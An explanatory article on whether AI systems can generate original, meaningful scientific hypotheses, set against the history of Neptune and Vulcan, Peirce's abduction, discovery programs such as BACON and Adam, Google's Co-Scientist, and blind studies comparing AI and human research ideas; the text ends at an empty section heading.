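# Can AI generate original, meaningful hypotheses as well as humans?

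## What separates a meaningful hypothesis from a list of testable ones?

Generating a hypothesis means proposing an answer to an open question before anybody has tested it. People have always done most of this work, but AI systems built on language models (programs that learn to predict text and then to follow instructions) can now list hundreds of testable hypotheses in minutes. Good scientists occasionally do something that looks different when they arrive at one new idea that matters. People disagree about whether AI can do that as well as humans, and much of the disagreement depends on what "an idea that matters" means. A case from nineteenth-century astronomy helps show the difference, because it included both a list of testable hypotheses and one very good hypothesis.

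### Uranus, Neptune and Vulcan

William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781, but observers had already recorded it about twenty times since 1690, mistaking it for a star each time (Eschker and Liu, 2024, *Towards Strong AI*). Astronomers therefore had more than a century of positions, which did not fit one orbit. In 1821 Alexis Bouvard calculated the planet's path from Newton's law of gravity, allowing for the pull of Jupiter and Saturn. He disregarded every sighting from before 1781 because they didn't match the mathematics, according to Science News' *Trust in gravity isn't always the best astronomy policy*. Over the following years, Uranus drifted off his new path as well.

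Some suspected that the old observations were bad. Others thought the ether, a thin medium that physicists then believed filled space, was slowing the planet down. Still others proposed a large moon, an unknown planet, or a change in the law of gravity at such a distance from the Sun. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier complained that everyone had "simply followed the inclination of their imagination" and offered nothing in support (translated in *The advance of Mercury's perihelion*, Berche and Medina, 2024).

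So the list already existed, and most of what was on it could be checked one way or another. What Le Verrier added was a way through it, which Laskar (2017) reconstructs in *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* from the proceedings of the French Academy of Sciences:

- He recalculated the effects of Jupiter and Saturn. The gap between theory and observation shrank but stayed larger than any plausible error of measurement.
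- He reworked the raw data behind the old sightings and selected 262 modern ones, so that he no longer had to trust anyone else's figures.
- He argued against the ether, the large moon and a passing comet.
- He kept a change in the law of gravity as a last resort, on the ground that closer study of the facts had defeated every earlier attempt to blame gravity.

That left a body acting on Uranus slowly and continuously. Le Verrier used a rule of thumb about the spacing of planets to guess that it lay about twice as far from the Sun as Uranus, then calculated where it had to be. With the extra planet in the equations, the errors fell to a few arcseconds (1/3600 of a degree each), including for the old sightings Bouvard had thrown away.

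On 18 September 1846, Le Verrier wrote to Johann Galle at the Berlin Observatory. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) recounts that Galle's director did not think much of the theory but felt some obligation to let him look. The letter arrived on 23 September, and that night Galle and his colleague Heinrich d'Arrest found a "star" that was missing from their chart. It was Neptune, less than one degree (52 arcminutes) from the predicted place. Le Verrier's estimate of its distance was less accurate. He had put its average distance from the Sun at about 36 times the Earth's, and no less than 35, but it is about 30.

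In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. Its perihelion, the point where it comes closest to the Sun, shifts a little with every orbit, and after he had allowed for all the known planets, 38 arcseconds per century remained unexplained. (The modern figure is 43.) He proposed an unseen planet, or a swarm of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*, an extract from Thomas Levenson's history of the episode, describes what happened next. A country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun. Le Verrier interrogated him, believed him, and computed an orbit, and astronomers named the planet Vulcan. Observers in Australia and India watched the Sun through the predicted dates in 1860 and saw nothing. The American astronomer Benjamin Gould took 42 photographs at the 1869 eclipse, and they showed no sign of the planet. Le Verrier predicted another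 crossing for October 1876, and that prediction failed too. Eclipse expeditions were still looking for Vulcan in 1908, according to *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (2014).

The hypothetical planet Vulcan could hardly have explained Mercury's orbit. *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion* (2022) puts its mass at 1.6 times Mercury's, large enough that people might have spotted it in antiquity. The rival explanation was a change in the law of gravity. Under Newton's law, the force falls with the square of the distance. The astronomer Asaph Hall showed that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for Mercury's orbit, but Berche and Medina point out that the same exponent gave wrong results for other planets. Einstein's new theory of gravity, general relativity, explained the orbit in 1915.

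A meaningful hypothesis can be false. Le Verrier reasoned much the same way about Uranus and Mercury, trusting Newton's law of gravity and looking for hidden matter to explain each planet's orbit. He was right about Uranus and wrong about Mercury, but nothing available to him in 1859 clearly showed that Mercury's case was different.

### Four words that come apart

A hypothesis here means a proposed answer to an open question that observation, experiment or proof could show to be wrong. This is close to the view of the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that tests can refute a hypothesis but never prove it. AI researchers often use the word more loosely. In *From Philosophy to NLU*, a survey of definitions, Wu and Rajtmajer found that it was used for suggestions for future work, any untested claim, and whole research proposals with test plans. Some of the larger counts of "AI-generated hypotheses"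 are probably due in part to this looser usage.

A hypothesis is testable if someone could check it with the instruments available at the time and would know which result counted against it. "Some unknown planet disturbs Uranus" was barely testable in the 1820s because observers didn't know where to point their telescopes. Once the hypothesis included a predicted position, Galle found the planet, Neptune, in one night.

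A hypothesis is original if it is new to the field. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery* sets out the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's distinction between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. The line can be hard to draw. Le Verrier's prediction of Neptune was new to nearly everyone who read it, but it was not the first. In England, John Couch Adams had finished a similar calculation in the autumn of 1845 and sent it to George Airy, the Astronomer Royal, who more or less ignored it. The idea of another planet was not new either, since Bouvard had raised it years before.

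A meaningful hypothesis explains something puzzling and, if true, would change what a field believes or does next. Any of these properties can turn up without the others:

| Proposal | Testable at the time? | New to the field? | Meaningful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old sightings of Uranus are faulty | Yes | No | Barely: the puzzle goes away and little else changes |
| Gravity loosens far from the Sun, by some unstated amount | Hardly | No | Yes |
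| Paris and Greenwich will agree on next year's positions of Uranus to within two arcseconds (an invented example) | Yes | Yes | No: it explains nothing |
| A planet beyond Uranus, at a stated position | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Vulcan | Yes | Yes | Yes, though false |

The invented row is the most relevant to AI, because statements like it are very easy to produce in bulk. Each one is specific, checkable, and quite possibly new.

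### Peirce's schema

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce gave the name abduction to reasoning from a surprising fact to an explanation that would make it unsurprising. His 1903 version has three lines:

1. "The surprising fact, C, is observed." Here C is the drift of Uranus. It surprises only people who have an exact prediction to compare it with.
2. "But if A were true, C would be a matter of course." Let A be a planet further out. Its pull would drag Uranus off the calculated path, so the drift is just what one should expect.
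3. "Hence, there is reason to suspect that A is true." Peirce claims no more than suspicion. Testing comes afterwards.

Peirce thought abduction was the only kind of inference that brings in a new idea. But the philosopher Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the new idea, A, already appears in the second line of Peirce's schema, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* explains. Whoever reasons this way must have thought of the planet before drawing the conclusion, so the schema cannot be how they thought of it. Peirce had partly conceded this in a passage quoted in *Peircean abduction* (Paavola, 2005), where he wrote that nobody can infer A until its "entire content is already present in the premiss".

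One reply is that the schema only selects, from ideas somebody already has, those that deserve a test, and that producing hypotheses is a separate job. Frankfurt rejected this reading too. He argued that any fact has endless possible explanations, so a filter that passes everything that would account for the fact is not much of a filter. Peirce himself joked that a physicist who meets an odd result could suppose that the dowager empress of China had pronounced a mystical word, and if she had, the result would follow. The encyclopedia's answer to Frankfurt is that entailing a fact is not enough to explain it, and that only a handful of hypotheses may explain it satisfactorily. This helps, but the filter then depends on what counts as "satisfactorily", which the schema does not define.

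Peirce also wanted scientists to rank hypotheses by economy, meaning the money, time, thought and energy that a test would take. Mohammadian, in *Beyond the Instinct-Inference Dichotomy*, illustrates this with the radio astronomers Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, who picked up a faint noise from empty sky in the mid-1960s. They could test whether New York City caused it by turning the antenna towards the city. To test whether the pigeons nesting in the antenna caused it, they had to evict the birds and clean up. To check whether a recent atomic explosion was responsible, they had to wait a long time to see if the signal faded. They excluded these easier-to-test causes before a casual conversation led them to the meaningful hypothesis, that the noise was a glow predicted to remain from the Big Bang. The discovery won them a Nobel Prize.

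Peirce wrote that "trillions of trillions" of hypotheses are possible, yet a physicist gets close to the right one after a dozen guesses at most. He concluded that people have an instinct for guessing, without which science could never have progressed. Mohammadian argues that abduction in Peirce's mature view covers both the instinctive guess and the rule-governed ranking of hypotheses. That may well be the best reading of Peirce, but attributing ideas to instinct doesn't explain how they arise. *Abductive Computational Systems* (Sood, Grace and colleagues, 2025) reviews theories of abduction and the computer systems that implement it, and concludes that neither adequately deals with generating creative hypotheses.

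### Does discovery have a method?

Several philosophers have thought the gap would never close. William Whewell wrote in 1840 that discovery begins with a "happy thought" for which no rule exists, though he added that the thought comes only to a prepared mind, like a spark that fires "a gun already loaded and pointed". Popper went further in the 1930s, arguing that how a new idea occurs to someone may interest psychologists but is "irrelevant to the logical analysis of scientific knowledge", which deals only with testing. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach named the two sides the context of discovery, which he left to psychology and sociology, and the context of justification, which he assigned to philosophy.

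If the origin of an idea has no bearing on its standing, then a hypothesis from a machine faces the same tests as one from a person, and nobody needs to settle whether the machine "really" reasoned. But this position doesn't help anyone decide which of a thousand untested ideas to try.

Norwood Russell Hanson, writing in the 1950s and 1960s, argued that discovery does have a logic. He adopted Peirce's schema but had its conclusion support a type of hypothesis, leaving the exact one to be worked out. For Uranus the type would be "some unseen mass", and Le Verrier's months of calculation would supply the details, which fits how the search went. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, historians no longer accept Hanson's main example, his account of how Kepler found the elliptical orbit of Mars, and philosophers regard his schema as too permissive. The schema also doesn't explain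 how the type of hypothesis comes to mind, which is the same objection Frankfurt raised.

From the 1970s on, Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI, took a different approach, treating discovery as problem-solving and problem-solving as search. The solver searches a space of possible states, using a set of operations to get from a starting state to a goal state. The space is usually far too big to search completely, so the solver uses heuristics, rules of thumb that steer it towards promising regions without guaranteeing success. Simon and his colleagues wrote programs that worked this way. BACON looked for regularities in tables of numbers, such as a quantity that stays constant or two that rise together. Given the right data, it recovered Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the Sun to the length of its year. KEKADA simulated how the biochemist Hans Krebs worked out the way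 the body makes urea.

These programs showed that at least part of discovery can run on explicit rules, which Popper's account would not lead one to expect. Critics replied that the hard part was done before the program started, because BACON's developers had already chosen which measurements mattered and what sort of law to look for. In real research, the space of possible answers is often unclear. The Uranus case supports both sides. Once Le Verrier had settled on one extra planet obeying Newton's law, finding its position was search in Simon's sense, hard but well defined. With Mercury, no search through that space could have succeeded, because it did not contain the answer.

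Boden's account of creativity deals with exactly this point. In her book *The Creative Mind* she distinguishes three kinds:

- Combining puts familiar ideas together in an unfamiliar way. In science this often means joining published facts or methods that nobody had joined before.
- Exploring works within an accepted way of thinking, a "conceptual space" with its own rules, and finds something there that nobody had noticed.
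- Transforming changes one of the rules, so that people can have thoughts that were impossible before.

On this scheme, the discovery of Neptune looks like exploring, since Newton's rules didn't change, and general relativity looks like transforming. But Eschker and Liu, whose statistical model of creativity is based partly on the Neptune story, count the discovery as a transformation of belief, because astronomers had to change their picture of what the solar system contains. The classification depends on whether the number of planets is a rule or a fact. Claims that an AI system has, or has not, had a transforming idea will probably be ambiguous in the same way.

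### Anomaly, analogy and judgement

Three ingredients recur in these accounts, and each is something one can test for in people or in AI.

An anomaly is an observation that contradicts accepted beliefs. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn argued that discovery begins with an anomaly, and that scientists need exact expectations to notice one. The French astronomer Michel Lalande had no such expectations when he recorded Neptune twice in May 1795, so he assumed the difference between the two positions was his own mistake.

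An analogy applies the relations in a known case to an unexplained one. An unseen planet had explained the irregularities in Uranus's orbit, so astronomers proposed that another, Vulcan, might explain Mercury's. The analogy relied on the relation between a hidden body and a disturbed orbit, not on surface features such as the planets' sizes or temperatures. It was a good analogy, but it misled astronomers for half a century.

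Judgement is deciding, before the test, which question or hypothesis deserves the effort. Le Verrier used judgement when he left doubting the law of gravity as a last resort, and Airy did when he set Adams's letter aside. The physicist Pierre Duhem thought that in such cases scientists have little to go on beyond "good sense".

### Which humans?

Most hypotheses that people produce are incremental, so measuring AI only against the prediction of Neptune would be a mistake. Kuhn used the term "normal science" for the everyday work of a field, which extends and refines an accepted theory and does not aim at novelty. When the psychologist Kevin Dunbar studied scientists reasoning in their own laboratories, he found that they often drew analogies, but mostly from closely related problems and rarely from very different fields.

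"Matching humans" can mean matching the typical scientist, whose next hypothesis is a sensible extension of the last paper. This standard is the easiest to study because there are plenty of such hypotheses to compare. A harder standard is the expert, who knows one problem as well as Le Verrier knew planetary orbits and can tell a promising idea from a merely possible one. Experts are often wrong too. Peirce described human insight as "not strong enough to be oftener right than wrong", so an AI system whose hypotheses mostly fail could still match them.

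The third standard is the rare scientist who founds a theory. There are too few founders to compare statistically, and almost every scientist who ever lived would fall short of this standard. An AI system could therefore outperform most working researchers at their daily job and still be far from meeting it.

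## How do AI systems produce hypotheses?

### Formulas that fit the data

BACON, the program that recovered Kepler's third law for Herbert Simon's group, did it with three rules. Two of its developers, Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, explain that the program takes a table of measurements and compares the columns two at a time:

- If two quantities rise together, divide one by the other and add the ratio to the table.
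- If one rises while the other falls, multiply them and add the product.
- If a quantity stays constant, report it as a law.

The earliest version worked on three imaginary planets, each with a distance from the Sun (D) and an orbital period (P):

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.33 | 3 | 1 |

A planet's distance (D) and period (P) rise together, so BACON computes D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so BACON multiplies it by D to get D²/P. Because D²/P rises as D/P falls, BACON multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which equals 1 for every planet. The cube of the distance is therefore proportional to the square of the period, which is Kepler's law. Most of BACON's power comes from applying its rules to their own results, which lets it build quantities that weren't in the original table.

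People find this task hard. In the experiment reported in *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people worked on the planetary figures without knowing what they were. Four found the law and a fifth came close, using rules of thumb much like BACON's.

In *Models of Scientific Discovery*, Heeffer is less impressed by the program. BACON's developers admitted that the three planets "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly", though a later version worked with approximate figures for real planets. BACON also rediscovered the law of refraction, which relates the sines of the angles a light ray makes on either side of a surface, but its developers had already put the sines in the table.

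Historical data might have misled a program that finds laws by fitting formulas. Ptolemy's second-century table for light passing from air into water gives refraction angles of 8, 15.5, 22.5, 29, 35, 40.5, 45.5 and 50 degrees for incoming angles of 10 to 80 degrees. Each increase is half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer attributes this to an old habit, dating back to Babylonian astronomy, of filling in tables with steadily shrinking steps. A program that fitted a formula to these numbers would find the table-maker's rule and miss the law of refraction.

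Even with good data, BACON finds only descriptions like the gas law, which relates pressure, volume and temperature. Langley and Zytkow contrast this law with the kinetic theory, which explains it by treating a gas as colliding particles. A meaningful hypothesis has to explain something puzzling, and Kepler's law, if anything, gave astronomers a new puzzle until Newton explained it with gravity.

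### Links between separate literatures

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson found a hypothesis by connecting two sets of papers that had nothing to do with each other. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, treats this as the start of an important route to hypotheses made with the help of machines. The method links a thing A to a thing C through something they share, B:

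1. Choose a problem, C. Swanson's was Raynaud's syndrome, in which small blood vessels in the fingers and toes clamp shut in the cold.
2. Collect the papers on C and list what they connect with it. Each item is a B. One was unusually viscous (thick) blood.
3. For each B, search the rest of the literature for things that affect it. Each of these is an A. One was fish oil, which makes blood less viscous.
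4. Discard every A that somebody has already connected with C in print.

Fish oil remained after the last step, so the hypothesis was that it might help people with Raynaud's. This simply recombined two published findings. King says nobody had connected them before because no human can read all the relevant papers.

The method tends to go wrong at the second step. If B is "blood" instead of "blood viscosity", nearly every substance in medicine qualifies as an A. Someone also has to check the direction of each effect, because a food that thickened the blood would pass the fourth step just as easily.

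### Adam's missing genes

Adam was a laboratory robot that Ross King's group at Aberystwyth University brought into service at the end of 2005. It worked on yeast. Biologists know most of the chemical reactions in a yeast cell, and an enzyme (a protein that speeds up a reaction) drives nearly every one, but for some of these enzymes nobody had identified the gene. Its makers, Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues (2010), in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery*, list the steps by which Adam guessed:

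1. Go through a logical model of yeast's metabolism and pick out an enzyme that has no known gene.
2. Look up the genes that make the same enzyme in other organisms.
3. Search yeast's own genome for genes with similar sequences.
4. Treat each match as a hypothesis of the form "this gene makes that enzyme".

Adam then used the model to make predictions. If a certain gene makes the enzyme, a yeast strain without that gene should grow differently when it gets a particular nutrient. The robot grew such strains next to normal yeast, with and without the nutrient, and compared the growth curves. It could set up as many as 1,000 experiments a day.

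Adam's reasoning follows Peirce's schema. A reaction happens although no known gene accounts for it. If the gene YER152C made the enzyme, the reaction would be expected, so there is reason to suspect YER152C. The idea comes from the sequence search, which answers Frankfurt's question about its origin. But this method gives every hypothesis the same form. Adam could match a gene to an enzyme, but it could not propose that the model was missing a whole kind of process.

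That limit caused a mistake. Adam proposed 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes and confirmed 12 of them by experiment. Its makers checked three of the conclusions by hand and found published evidence for six more, so part of the support was already in print. But Adam also concluded that a gene called YIL033C makes the enzyme glutaminase. The gene is in fact known to code for part of a protein that regulates metabolism, which could produce the same growth curves. Adam's model contained no regulation of that type, so it never considered the alternative. (The gene may do both jobs.)

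People had supplied that model. According to the University of Cambridge, biologist Stephen Oliver and his colleague Pınar Pir helped build it, and they also designed the basic format of the experiments.

### What a language model does when asked for an idea

A language model needs no table of variables and no logical model to answer the question "what might explain this?" It generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it gives every token i in its vocabulary a score, s(i), and turns the scores into probabilities:

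p(i) = exp(s(i)/T) / Σ exp(s(j)/T)

The sum runs over all the tokens, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Training raises the scores of tokens that tended to come next in similar passages, so common continuations come out most often. Later training to follow instructions or to reason changes the scores but not how tokens are drawn.

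Suppose somebody trained a model only on texts from before 1860 and asked it why Mercury's perihelion drifts. For simplicity, treat three possible answers as single tokens, with invented probabilities at a temperature of 1:

| Answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unseen planet | 88% | 70% | 54% |
| Faulty observations | 11% | 25% | 32% |
| A change in the law of gravity | 0.5% | 5% | 14% |

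Soon after Neptune was discovered, astronomers expected hidden matter, so the model's probabilities would probably favor that explanation too. A higher temperature makes the unusual answer more common, but never more likely than the planet, because the formula preserves the order of the probabilities. It also makes every unlikely bad answer more common, and at high enough settings the text stops making sense.

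Asking repeatedly helps more. If the change in gravity comes up 5% of the time, the chance of getting it at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. But about 14 of the 20 answers will be the unseen planet, and nothing will indicate which answer is the important one.

A language model can produce ideas it has never read, because the probability of each next word depends on everything in the prompt. If the prompt contains one paper on fish oil and blood viscosity and another on viscosity in Raynaud's patients, "fish oil might help" becomes a likely continuation even if no document has ever contained it. Retrieval software uses this by searching the literature and adding what it finds to the prompt. The model can then work from particular papers, including ones published after its knowledge cutoff (the date at which its training text ends). Reasoning models, which work through intermediate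 steps before answering, get a similar effect from their own text, since each step changes what is likely to come next.

### One research goal inside Co-Scientist

Google's Co-Scientist has a language model follow a procedure modelled on how scientists work. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of agents, which are language models that act over many steps with tools such as search. The agents differed mainly in their instructions, and all ran on Gemini 2.0, a family of models from around the start of 2025 that Google has since replaced. The agent that reviews a hypothesis may therefore miss the same errors as the agent that wrote it.

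The running example concerns ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The research goal is a new hypothesis about phosphorylation of the nuclear pore complex as a cause of ALS. The complex is a gate in the envelope around a cell's nucleus, and phosphorylation attaches a phosphate group to a protein, which often switches the protein on or off. The scientist has already named the disease, the structure and the chemical change, and the system has to work out how they might connect.

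A Supervisor agent turns the goal into a list of preferences, constraints and criteria, then divides the computing resources among the other agents. The Generation agent searches the web, summarises the papers it finds and writes hypotheses that build on the summary. It also simulates debates between experts and looks for chains of smaller assumptions that would lead to a discovery if they were all true.

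Each hypothesis then goes to the Reflection agent, which acts as a peer reviewer. It first discards obviously flawed hypotheses in a quick review without search, then gives the rest a full review with a literature search. The agent also splits a hypothesis into assumptions, splits those into smaller ones, and checks each separately. If an assumption is wrong, the agent judges whether the hypothesis depends on it.

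Search makes a large difference to how the agent judges novelty. Gottweis and colleagues gave the agent ideas that scientists had already published, which should score low. The agent rated their novelty at 6.14 out of 10 on average without search and 2.38 with it. Search helped much less on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The agent's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones rose from 0.643 to 0.651, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

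In one of the reviews, which resembles abduction, the agent searches published experiments for findings that the hypothesis would explain better than existing accounts do. It found nothing important for the ALS hypothesis, which Gottweis and colleagues say often happens. The review also reverses Peirce's order, since it starts with an explanation and then looks for facts.

A Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses to deal with the repetition that sampling produces, and a Ranking agent runs a tournament among them. The Evolution agent then tries to improve the top-ranked hypotheses. It may fill gaps from the literature, merge two hypotheses, simplify one to make it easier to test, or propose something unlike the current set. Each revision enters the tournament as a new competitor, so a bad revision can't replace a good original. In an automatic evaluation, this step raised the average quality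 score from 4.7 to 5.6 out of 10.

Finally, the Meta-review agent summarises recurring criticisms and adds them to the other agents' prompts for the next round. For example, if nine in ten reviews of candidate ALS drugs noted that the drug could not get from the blood into the brain, every later review would check for this. The system learns only through its prompts, and the underlying model does not change. When the run ends, the agent writes the scientist an overview of the leading hypotheses, with suggested experiments.

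### Keeping score

The Ranking agent uses Elo ratings, which Arpad Elo devised for chess players. When hypothesis A meets hypothesis B, their ratings R give A an expected score between 0 and 1:

E(A) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

After the match, A's rating changes by K × (S − E(A)), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

Co-Scientist gives every new hypothesis an Elo rating of 1,200. Suppose a new hypothesis, A, is matched against B, which is rated 1,400, and K = 32, a common value in chess. A's expected score is 1/(1 + 10^(200/400)), or about 0.24. If A wins, it gains 32 × (1 − 0.24), or about 24 points, which raises it to 1,224 and lowers B to 1,376. If A loses, as expected, it drops only about 8 points. The upset changes the ratings about three times as much as the expected result, so a strong new hypothesis rises quickly.

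The system rates hypotheses in a tournament, but an LLM judge, a language model standing in for a human expert, decides each match, whereas in chess the rules determine the winner. How closely such judges agree with experts is a separate question. The system compares leading hypotheses in a simulated debate over several turns and weaker ones in a single comparison. Each match moves points from the loser to the winner, so the ratings are purely relative, and a poor hypothesis can rank first if the others are also poor. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from later in a run had higher ratings than earlier ones, but those ratings came from the system's own tournament.

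### Why the output is a list

Co-Scientist needs such an elaborate tournament because computers can propose hypotheses much faster than experts can assess them. If a hypothesis is any statement of the form "X is linked to Y", then 1,000 concepts, such as drugs, diseases and proteins, yield 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 hypotheses, counting each pair once. A computer can list them in about a second, but an expert who spent ten minutes on each would need 83,250 hours, or roughly 40 years of full-time work. There are more than 166 million possible groups of three concepts.

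Hardly any of these statements would explain anything, so nearly all the work is choosing among them. Adam had 13 enzymes to match with yeast's roughly 6,000 genes, which allowed about 78,000 pairings. These were narrowed to 20, mainly by sequence similarity. When Google's researchers used Co-Scientist to match 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer, there were 78,200 possible pairs. According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system can explore thousands of research directions and spends most of its computing on checking hypotheses.

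Which hypotheses survive depends on the criteria. By default, Co-Scientist checks whether a hypothesis fits the goal and is plausible, novel, testable and safe. Scientists can add criteria, but the default ones don't cover whether a hypothesis explains something puzzling or would change the field if true. Unless a scientist adds such a criterion, a hypothesis's importance has to come mostly from the goal.

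### What people supply

| Method | Question | Vocabulary | Data | Scoring rule | The machine's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BACON | People choose the quantities to relate | People name the variables | People enter the measurements | People decide that a constant counts as a law | Searching for formulas and building new quantities |
| Swanson's method | A person picks the disease | Terms in published papers | Journal articles | A person judges which links mean something | Finding shared terms |
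| Adam | People ask which genes make which enzymes | People write the logical model | Gene databases and yeast strains from people | People choose the similarity search and the statistics | Proposing genes, designing and running experiments |
| Language model alone | A person writes the prompt | The model learns it from text | Developers collect the training text | None, apart from the probabilities | Writing the hypotheses |
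| Co-Scientist | A scientist writes the goal | The model learns it from text | Literature, databases and the scientist's own files | Developers write default criteria, and the scientist can change them | Writing, reviewing, ranking and revising |

The biggest change over these decades is in the range of concepts a system can use. BACON could build new quantities only from the ones people had given it, while a language model can use almost any concept that people have written about. Machines now also do much of the scoring, but people still write the criteria, and in every row a person chose the question.

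Nature Asia (2026) reports that the teams behind Co-Scientist and Robin, another multi-agent system whose paper *Nature* published on the same day, both want a scientist to stay involved throughout. For Co-Scientist's study of drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, an expert clinician needed less than an hour to write the goal. Going through the results and choosing what to test in the laboratory took about three hours.

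## Do AI research ideas hold up against human ones?

Since 2024, several studies have had the same judges assess AI and human research ideas. Most of these studies used ideas about AI research, because experiments in that field need only computers and judges are easy to find. The ideas are usually proposals for a method, such as a new way of instructing a language model so that it makes fewer factual errors. Each contains a hypothesis, since the method may not work, but few explain anything puzzling. The studies therefore mostly compare AI with typical working scientists.

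### Ideas judged on paper

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) ran the first large test in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They asked 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to each write one new idea about prompting (how to word or structure a model's instructions). Most were PhD students, and all had published at a major AI venue. Each picked one of seven topics, such as safety, mathematics or factual accuracy, and had ten days. They spent 5.5 hours on average and earned $300 each, with a $1,000 bonus for the five best ideas.

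The AI side was an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model that the AI company Anthropic released in June 2024. For each topic the agent worked as follows:

1. It searched the literature and collected up to 120 papers.
2. It wrote 4,000 short ideas, with a random ten of the best papers in the prompt each time and an instruction not to repeat earlier titles.
3. Software removed near-duplicates. Only about 200 of the 4,000 ideas survived.
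4. The model compared the survivors in pairs over five rounds, and the top-ranked ones became its entries.

For every human idea, the agent supplied one on the same topic. Si and co-authors also made a third set by having one of them pick the agent's best ideas by hand. A language model then rewrote all the ideas in a uniform style. In a small check, experts distinguished the rewritten AI ideas from the human ones no better than chance. Finally, 79 reviewers wrote 298 reviews without knowing where each idea came from.

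| Average score out of 10 | Human ideas | AI ideas, picked by the AI | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' advantage in novelty held up in every statistical analysis Si and colleagues ran. The other differences were less robust, and the ideas the agent itself picked had no reliable lead in the overall score. The novelty gap was also modest. If the scores followed bell curves, a random rating of an AI idea would beat a random rating of a human idea about 62% of the time.

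Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but barely with feasibility (0.10). A proposal could therefore do well by sounding new, whether or not it was feasible. The reviewers also disagreed a lot. When half of them sorted ideas into the best and worst quarters, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The same measure was 66% for papers at a 2021 AI conference.

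### The same ideas after a hundred hours of work

A year later, the same team had experts carry out the ideas (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). The team let each expert choose preferred topics, then randomly assigned them an idea without saying whether it came from a person or an AI. The experts had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method itself. Of the 66 who started, 43 finished, 24 with AI ideas and 19 with human ones. They worked 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

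| Average score out of 10 | Human, as an idea | Human, carried out | AI, as an idea | AI, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The human ideas kept nearly the same scores on everything except the overall mark. The AI ideas' scores fell by one to two points on every measure and ended up below the human ones. The evidence that the AI scores fell further is statistically solid, but the evidence that they ended up lower is not. Human ideas were significantly ahead overall when every review was counted separately. But none of the final differences was significant when each idea was counted once, which is the more cautious method because several people review the same project. Si and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that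 human and AI ideas would differ after execution, and concluded that 43 projects were too few to confirm it.

Some of the fall may be luck, because ideas with unusually high scores tend to drop on a second rating when ratings are this noisy. The 24 AI ideas had scored 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the first study averaged about 5.5. The 19 human ideas had scored a little below their group's average. Even if both differences were entirely luck, they would explain only about 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the AI ideas fell further than the human ones on effectiveness. The people carrying out human ideas also spent longer on them (113 hours against 94), though reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups.

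What the reviewers could see probably explains most of this. When they had only a proposal to read, they had to imagine the results, and they often imagined good ones. One reviewer wrote that an AI idea for reducing bias would make a solid paper "assuming the experiments are successful and thorough". Once there were results, the reviewers judged those instead. An AI idea called "Empathetic Cascading Networks" turned out to be little better than asking the model to show empathy. Reviewers also noticed faults that weren't apparent in the proposals, such as weak baselines (the existing methods a new one has to beat), unsuitable measures of success and high running costs.

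AI ideas also tended to be too ambitious for the three months allowed. Six of them called for human experts or native speakers to judge the results, and the people doing the work replaced these judges with a language model to save time and money. No human idea needed that change. One of the six, about having a model play roles from different cultures, had excited reviewers largely because native speakers would judge the results. After the change, a reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the method worked. But leaving out the six ideas doesn't alter the result, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of it.

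The drop in novelty is odder, because the method was the same before and after. Possibly a proposal with a striking name and a fluent rationale looks newer than the program it becomes. A smaller study, *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026), fits this explanation. It used 26 pairs of ideas, each with a version that researchers had carried out and a rewrite that nobody had tested. A judge given only the text preferred the untested rewrite in ten pairs, and access to a literature search did not prevent this.

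### Agents that do the research as well

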